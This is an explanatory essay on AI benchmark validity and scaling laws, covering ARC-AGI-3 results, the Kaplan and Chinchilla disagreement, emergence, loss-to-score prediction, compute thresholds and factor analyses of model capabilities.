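Before the scores rose, Chollet had taken the opposite view, saying that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. A statement made in advance deserves more weight than an interpretation chosen after seeing the results. The designers had also expected models to need many more actions than people, even when the models won. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so brute force does not plausibly explain its score.

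Cost per task can also help to detect brute force. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but its best run cost $18,817. The run included only some of the 135 games, so it cost more than $139 per game, over ten times the roughly $13 per game that ARC Prize paid its human participants before bonuses.

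A low cost proves little by itself, however. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It is this cheap partly because they supplied it with suitable ideas about the puzzles. In Chollet's terms, these ideas are strong priors, which count against the program's intelligence. A record of computing costs does not include them.

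Performance on unseen formats is better evidence because practice on ARC helps less there. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with two other models. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way.

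Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result may be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by a smaller amount. Most likely, the model became better at unfamiliar games in general, and improved even more at games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

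Every model on the leaderboard that scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 also scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two versions probably require some of the same abilities. But a model can do well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and fail almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games, as Inkling 2 Small did.

The rise from below 1% to 100% in eight months also overstates how much models improved. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so scores on each version start near zero partly by design. A model that scores 95% on one version and 1% on the next has not lost any ability. For the same reason, a low first score does not show how far models are from general intelligence.

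ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The next version of the benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas. The most informative scores will come from models that finished training before their developers could see the new format.

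## What do the quantities in a scaling law stand for?

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. Researchers have disagreed about which parameters to count when measuring size, what the fitted numbers describe, and how well a model's success at predicting text indicates its abilities.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. This is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the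 loss over text that the models had not seen in training, and fitted three power laws:

- L = (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>0.076</sup>
- L = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>0.095</sup>
- L = (C<sub>c</sub>/C)<sup>0.050</sup>

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of operations in training, which AI researchers call compute. Each law applies when only its own quantity (N, D or C) limits the model. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. Doubling N, for example, multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95. The constants N<sub>c</sub>, D<sub>c</sub> and C<sub>c</sub> depend on how researchers divide text into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them. Researchers usually estimate C as 6ND, or six operations per parameter for each training token, so how they count N also affects C.

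Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a single formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

The term A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss due to limited training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, which is how unpredictable text is even to an ideal reader.

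That would make E a fact about language, but its value comes from extending a fitted curve to infinity. The original fit gave 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data and refitted the same formula, which gave 1.82. An ideal model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 18% on the original estimate and about 16% on the new one. The change is modest, but it came from the same formula and much the same data. A different formula could change E much more, and the laws of Kaplan and colleagues have no such term.

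### Which parameters count?

Both groups used their results to work out how to divide a compute budget, C, between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as C<sup>0.73</sup>, and Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that it grows as C<sup>0.50</sup>. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following the 2020 result would use 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data, while one following the 2022 result would increase both tenfold.

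Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of benchmarks. This showed that their advice was better, but it didn't explain why the two studies had disagreed.

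Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to the definition of N. A language model has embedding parameters, mostly a table with a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these out because models with different numbers of layers then followed a single trend. Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The choice makes an enormous difference for small models, as two of the model shapes in the 2020 study show:

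| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Parameters with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 128 numbers per token | 0.39 million | 6.96 million |
| 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per token | 1.47 billion | 1.56 billion |

The larger model has 3,750 times as many parameters as the smaller one if embeddings are excluded, but only 224 times as many if they are included. Suppose both models are the best size for their compute budgets, and the larger one needs 224 times as much data. If all parameters are counted, compute grows by a factor of 224², so the exponent relating model size to compute is 0.50. If embeddings are excluded, the exponent is about 0.60.

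Pearce and Song did this calculation for the whole range of sizes. They converted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to parameters without embeddings and simulated models as small as those in the 2020 study. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and, using the same losses, got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. At large sizes, embeddings are a negligible share of the model, so the two counts give the same exponent.

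Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found other causes as well. They point out that 0.73 was already a corrected figure. The raw result in the 2020 study was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues lowered to allow for processing too many tokens in each training step. Porian and colleagues came close to the raw result in their own experiments, then changed the method one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell as follows:

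| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Instead tune other settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and it is about as large as the table of embeddings. The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each step, and during warm-up it rises gradually from a low value. The warm-up in the 2020 study was so long that small models needed extra data to complete it, which made the best amount of data seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

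Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the learning rate falls later in training, but correcting this lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Pearce and Song show that the choice of what to count can by itself turn the 2022 law into something like the 2020 one. Porian and colleagues show that in actual training runs this choice accounted for less than half of the gap, measured from the raw result. The rest came from small models that were poorly trained for their size. A scaling law is meant to describe the best loss a model of a given size can reach, and a poorly trained model does not reach it.

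Neither explanation settles which count is the right measure of scale. Kaplan and colleagues chose the one that gave the simplest law. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, partly because embeddings hold meaningful information about words. Mixture-of-experts models make the choice harder, since they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) counts only the active ones. The active count is a sensible measure of computation per token, but a model's capacity to store facts might depend more on the total.

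### What determines the exponent?

A scaling law would do more than summarize past training runs if a theory could predict its exponent from some other measurable quantity. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. Photographs of a vase may have a million pixels each, but if only the camera's height and angle change between them, their intrinsic dimension is two.

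Their argument treats a model as something that divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and fits a flat surface in each:

1. In d dimensions, cells of width s number about s<sup>−d</sup>, and the model needs a parameter or so for each, so N is proportional to s<sup>−d</sup>.
2. If the true function is smooth, the error within a cell is proportional to s<sup>2</sup>.
3. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s<sup>4</sup>.
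4. Since s is proportional to N<sup>−1/d</sup>, the loss is proportional to N<sup>−4/d</sup>.

The exponent α should therefore be about 4/d. Halving the cell width divides the loss by 16, but it requires 16 times as many parameters in four dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 40.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan needed an estimate of d that did not come from the scaling law. They fed data through a trained network and recorded the activations, the list of numbers a layer produces for each input. Treating each list as a point, they compared its distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In theory, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a share 2<sup>−d</sup> of the points, which is half of them in one dimension, a quarter in two and about 0.1% in ten. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d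 beyond that.

The prediction worked well for a simple image classifier and for artificial data, where networks learned to imitate a random network with 2 to 19 inputs. For language, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the estimate from a small version of GPT-2 was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan say this is consistent with the theory, which strictly requires only that α be at least 4/d, because the loss can fall faster if the data have a simple structure. But an estimate of 500 would also have been consistent, so the result supports the theory only weakly. They also got a dimension of only about 7 when they used tokens from a single passage, and conceded that one number may not describe the data well.

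The 2022 formula makes the mismatch worse. In the theory, the loss approaches the entropy of the text as models grow, so the relevant exponent is the one for the loss above E. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this exponent at 0.34, which implies a dimension of about 12. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a different formula, d = 2/α, and gets about 5.7 from the 2022 results. Either number could be called the dimension of language, but unless an independent estimate agrees with one of them, the calculation only restates the exponent.

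Such a dimension may also not exist. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtained scaling laws from models trained on random walks through networks of points. These walks are sequences of separate tokens, which do not obviously lie on any continuous surface, so this explanation does not seem to apply to them.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for the amount of data from two properties of text. The first, γ, is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more preceding text. The second, β, is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with the distance between them. More data makes weaker correlations detectable, so the model can use text from further back. The predicted exponent is γ/(2β), which is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185, for a collection of short stories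 and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both roughly matched how loss fell with more data in models trained on those texts.

This is a stricter test than the one for GPT-2, because the theory gives a number and has no adjustable constants. The test is not fully independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, but several quite different kinds of model gave similar values. Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on small datasets, where models could use only a few tens of preceding tokens. The theory does not cover the exponent for parameters.

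### From loss to benchmark scores

Even a perfectly understood scaling law would predict only loss. Kearns notes that scaling laws originally described how well models predict text similar to their training data, whereas AI researchers have aimed for intelligent behaviour. The two are related because people write down arguments and calculations, so a model that predicts such text better is also better at reproducing the results of human reasoning.

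The average loss gives every token the same weight, so a great improvement in reasoning could barely lower it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 0.1 to 0.9. Its average loss falls by only (ln 9)/1,000, or about 0.002. Doubling the number of parameters would lower a loss of 2 by about 0.1, around 50 times as much.

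Forecasters often skip the loss and relate benchmark scores directly to compute. A score cannot exceed 100%, so they use an S-shaped curve such as

score = 1/(1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>b</sup>)

where C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute that gives a score of 50% and b sets how steep the curve is. If b is 0.5, three successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score from 50% to 76%, 91% and 97%. The gains shrink although the odds of a correct answer rise by the same factor each time. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that overall scores on two large collections of tasks fitted such a curve.

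In a later version of this work, Owen (2024) used smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels out some of their irregularities, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that a larger model will do better overall without knowing which tasks it will learn to do.

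*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a similar curve to progress in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The curve's upper limit is an estimate. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good fit shows that progress on such problems is predictable, but not that this progress carries over to other problems.

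### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that sudden jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of metric.

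Suppose a task's answer is 30 tokens long, the model is equally likely to get each token right, and its errors are independent. The table shows five models in order of size.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with all 30 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.975 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but if the evaluator requires an exact match, the two smallest models seem to lack the ability almost completely and the largest seems to have it. Both columns reflect the same underlying change in the models.

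This doesn't make the smoother metric the better measure of the ability. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a customer can't use a sum that is nearly right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that for general capabilities, people often care about the metric that jumps, and that researchers may think of the smooth one only after seeing the jump. In the example above, someone could have predicted the 74% from the trend in accuracy per token, but only if they knew in advance how long the answers would be and that the errors would be independent.

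Some jumps in performance also remain under smooth metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at various stages of training on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level. The same happened when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which can change gradually.

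*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models fell into separate groups, some much better than others at sums longer than those in training. The groups remained separate even when the metric was the highest loss on any single token, which has no threshold. Each model may therefore either learn a skill or not, with larger models more likely to learn it. A smooth average over many training runs would hide this split between models.

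*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. According to the review, it is still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. On a causal account of validity like Borsboom's, that is the question that matters, and scores alone are unlikely to answer it.

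### How often does the loss predict the score?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as the loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose suddenly, got worse, or changed direction. The 39% applies to one set of models and tasks, but the tasks included well-known benchmarks.

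The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a benchmark of questions about short passages. The models trained on RedPajama scored higher at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 scored higher when it was measured on computer code. A reported loss is therefore incomplete without the name of the text it was measured on.

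*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.15, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35, its loss on the correct option is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

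Better methods can solve part of this problem. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses model size and training data to predict the loss on a particular task, then uses that loss to predict the score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to scores as long as the training data stay the same, even if the type of model changes. Loss is therefore a good guide for a developer comparing its own models on fixed data, but a much poorer one for comparing models from different companies, which train on different data that they often keep secret.

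### Compute as a measure of capability

A model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would reach the EU AI Act's threshold for high-impact capabilities, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at about 290 billion parameters. A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the figure does not depend on how the model is prompted.

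Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability. Chinchilla outscored Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after a similar amount of training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) likewise treats model families as differing in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. Increasing that computation raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 by about 12 points.

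Economists and forecasters try to account for better methods with a quantity called effective compute, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes as compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match what an old method achieved with 10<sup>25</sup>, it is ten times as efficient, and its 10<sup>24</sup> operations count as 10<sup>25</sup> operations of effective compute. *GATE* cites estimates that efficiency doubles every 16, 9 or 8 months, and acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification.

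At the fastest of these rates, a model trained 30 months later could need only about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, far below the EU's threshold, to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10<sup>25</sup>.

That calculation assumes that a better method is better by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is mostly false. The improvements that helped equally at all scales together increased training efficiency less than tenfold. Two other changes, whose benefits grow with compute, accounted for 88% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure relies partly on extrapolation. The two changes were the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the switch from the 2020 advice on model size to the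 2022 advice. The 2020 advice was wrong partly because of how researchers counted parameters, so some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from correcting that error.

An invented example shows why this matters for measuring progress. Suppose an old method has a loss of C<sup>−0.10</sup> and a new one has a loss of C<sup>−0.12</sup>, where C is compute in multiples of some small budget. To match the new method's loss at compute C, the old one needs compute of C<sup>1.2</sup>.

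| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10 times |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 100 times |

If developers increase their budgets from 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>, the measured gain rises from 10-fold to 100-fold, even if no one invents a new method. An analyst who used the new method as the reference would find no progress over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends strongly on the reference method, and that progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. A model far below the EU's threshold may therefore gain less from better methods than calculated above.

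*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula, capability = algorithms × compute, is wrong. It compares algorithmic progress to the part of economic growth that economists cannot attribute to labour or capital. Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly and usually define it as whatever compute does not explain, so any mistake in the assumed effect of compute also distorts their estimate of algorithmic progress.

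But the paper offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that help small models more, and the past relationship between compute and efficiency would be a poor guide to what they would find.

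## Do patterns across many benchmarks reveal capabilities or only model size?

Researchers can use the scores of many models on many benchmarks to infer what abilities might explain them, rather than starting from size or compute as scaling laws do. An estimate based on many benchmarks should be less affected by the faults of any one of them. But it may reflect anything that makes some models score higher than others, most obviously size.

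### Factors, components and items

The simplest tool for this is the latent factor model, which psychologists use for human test scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, and f is the model's values on a smaller number of unobserved factors. L contains the loadings, which describe how strongly each factor affects each benchmark. The term e is the part of each score that is specific to that benchmark, including random error.

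Suppose a reasoning factor has a loading of 0.9 on a mathematics benchmark and 0.3 on a trivia quiz. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.9 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 0.3 in trivia. If nothing else connects the two tests, their scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Researchers estimate the loadings from such correlations.

In an exploratory analysis, software estimates all the loadings, and the researchers name each factor after the benchmarks it affects most. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide in advance which factors affect which benchmarks, then check whether the data fit. Names chosen afterwards are somewhat suspect because different sets of factors can fit the data equally well. For example, replacing "reasoning" and "knowledge" with "overall strength" (their sum) and "balance" (their difference) would leave every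 predicted score unchanged, as long as the loadings were adjusted to match.

Principal component analysis (PCA) resembles factor analysis but has no error term. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible, and each later component does the same for the variation that remains. If every pair of five benchmarks correlates at 0.5, a factor model attributes half of the variation to a common factor and half to error terms specific to each benchmark. The first principal component accounts for 60%, because it includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark. It would account for 20% even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. A large first component is therefore weaker evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common than an equally large factor, especially when there are few benchmarks.

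Item response theory works with individual questions. Its simplest form is the Rasch model from the earlier discussion of scales, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

where θ is ability and β is difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Extensions of the model can add a discrimination factor, like α in Zhang and colleagues' model of safety, or a minimum probability for guessing, such as 20% for a question with five options.

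### A general factor in model scores

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 34 tasks and identified three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. According to Kearns, the fit was poor. The analysis scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models. The comprehension factor was the largest, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Its name is rather loose, because it also affected scores on tests of factual knowledge, common sense and deduction.

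In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They had planned a confirmatory test of broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. The version that fit had a general factor affecting every test and a smaller factor that mixed reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

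The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, whereas general intelligence typically accounts for 40–50% in people. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, because evidence for that should include tests of spatial as well as verbal ability. In their subtitle, they ask whether the factor might instead reflect achievement, which is more like the result of a good education.

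Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were mainly interested in prediction. They used PCA to reduce each model's scores on seven benchmarks to three numbers, which they treated as capabilities (s). Within a family of models, such as the Llama 3.1 models, each capability grows with the logarithm of training compute C:

s ≈ t log C + v

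A model family's values of t and v describe how well it turns compute into capability. An S-shaped curve relates the three capabilities to the score on a new task. Ruan and colleagues fitted this curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones, which worked better than predicting from compute or parameter counts alone. They could also use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent.

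A smaller analysis in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found the most dominant component of all:

| Study | Models | Method | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Exploratory factor analysis | Largest of three factors: 33% of the shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | PCA, seven benchmarks | First component: about 80% |
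| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | PCA, five benchmarks | First component: 90% |

The percentages are higher toward the bottom of the table partly because the last two studies used PCA on a few benchmarks. But all four studies found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

### Is the general factor just size?

If a researcher tests children aged 5 to 15 on vocabulary, arithmetic and sprinting, the scores will correlate because older children do better at all three. A factor analysis would produce a strong general factor that mostly reflects age. Designers of intelligence tests avoid this problem by comparing children with others of the same age.

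Kearns suspects that studies of language models have made this mistake with size. He argues that factor models leave out what scaling laws have established, that larger models do better at most things, while Ruan and colleagues' method leaves out measurement error. His structured capabilities model includes both:

- capabilities = w log n + error
- scores = L × capabilities + error

Here n is the number of parameters, and w is how much each capability grows with size. Kearns also converted the scores to log-odds after correcting for guessing, because percentages flatten near the top and bottom of the scale.

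He fitted the model to 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and compared it with an ordinary factor model of the same converted scores:

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Akaike information criterion (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |

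The factor model without size fits slightly better on the first two measures. Kearns gives more weight to the Akaike criterion, which measures how likely a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Including size greatly improves the result on this criterion, but that mainly shows that size helps to predict scores, which scaling laws had already established.

Kearns then tested his model's predictions by hiding one task at a time and estimating capabilities from the other 18. He used the AI models with the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model and 1.473 for principal components. His model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one task, which involves working out when something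 happened.

Different tests can thus favour different statistical models of the same scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares a single index with several factors and reports a similar disagreement between structural and predictive tests of economic benchmarks.

Kearns's strongest claim is that the general factor is an illusion. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, which included model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he converted the scores to log-odds and left size out. The dominant factor seems to have depended more on the scale of the scores than on whether the analysis included size.

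Other results in the thesis suggest that size is only part of the explanation. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Predicting the hidden tasks from size alone gave an error of 3.561, about three times that of his model. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained only about a quarter of the variation in their general factor.

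The rest could come from a general ability, but more or better training data would also raise many scores at once. Chinchilla, for example, beat the much larger Gopher because it had more training data. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of everything a developer can do to improve a model, and controlling for it leaves much of the confounding in place.

A correlation with size is also weak evidence against a measure, because any valid measure of capability will correlate with size if larger models are more capable. Comparing models of the same size that were trained differently would be more informative. Kearns acknowledges that his results cannot establish what causes the scores, and suggests that future studies intervene on models' internal circuits.

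### Is there a population of models?

Psychologists usually test a sample of people to draw conclusions about a larger population. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would leave the failures out of the sample. The field also changes so quickly that factors found in one year may not exist in the next. The leaderboard he used closed in March 2025 because its tests had become outdated for models that reason at length or act as agents.

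Many models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed about 85%, largely because they were redundant. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results. If his sample contained as many near-copies, it held far fewer than 4,395 independent observations, and statistics that treat every model as independent would exaggerate how certain the results are. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which estimates from item response theory were unstable when the sample of models was small or clustered.

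A factor analysis can still describe the models in the sample, for example by showing which of 50 benchmarks are redundant for them. The sample needs to represent a wider population when a researcher claims that language models in general have three abilities, or expects the next model to follow the same pattern. If a company trained a model intensively on mathematics and little else, the old correlation between mathematics and reading comprehension would be a poor guide to that model's abilities.

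### Separating safety from reasoning

The same methods can show when a benchmark measures general ability under another name. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities and training compute. Developers could therefore present an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

Ai2's BenchMIRT analyzes more than 34,000 questions with a form of item response theory that models several abilities instead of one. It found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ tracks reasoning. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and when researchers use it to measure safety, a model does well by lacking or withholding that knowledge. Scores measured this way correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning and had no significant correlation with safety. A model can apparently look safe on this test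 mainly by being less capable. That may be fine if the aim is to measure how much harm a model could do, but the score is weak evidence of whether a capable model would refuse to help.

Analyzing individual questions also shows that a single benchmark can measure more than one thing. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. Scores on the harmful requests mostly reflect safety, while scores on the harmless ones are more closely related to reasoning, perhaps because recognizing that a request is harmless requires understanding it. In HarmBench, scores on requests for phishing emails reflect safety much more than scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics do.

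BenchMIRT was 79% accurate at predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on the benchmark. The plain average was slightly better for ranking models on unseen questions, though. Ai2 found the same two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, each time it repeated the analysis, so the result is reliable for these data. But it is also unsurprising, since six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety. A different collection of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

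In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead estimated one ability per benchmark for each model, using eight safety benchmarks, then looked for common factors among the eight. They explain that this works only if no question draws on more than one ability. A question that rewarded both harmlessness and truthfulness would blend the two and could distort the factors. The mixtures that Ai2 found are a reason to check this assumption before relying on such factors.

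### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, because no single test can track progress for long. This scale became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles item response theory but treats each whole benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty.

An invented example shows how this can compare models that have no benchmark in common. For simplicity, the example uses the Rasch curve for both benchmarks.

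| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | Not tested | 73% |

On the Rasch curve, B's scores put its ability two units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and one unit below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. C is one unit above the hard benchmark and A is level with the easy one, so C is four units more able than A.

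The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had trained on the easy benchmark's questions and scored 95%, C's lead over A would grow to five units, even though neither A nor C had changed. The real index has many overlapping models and benchmarks, so one inaccurate score matters less. Errors can still add up if contamination generally inflates scores on older benchmarks.

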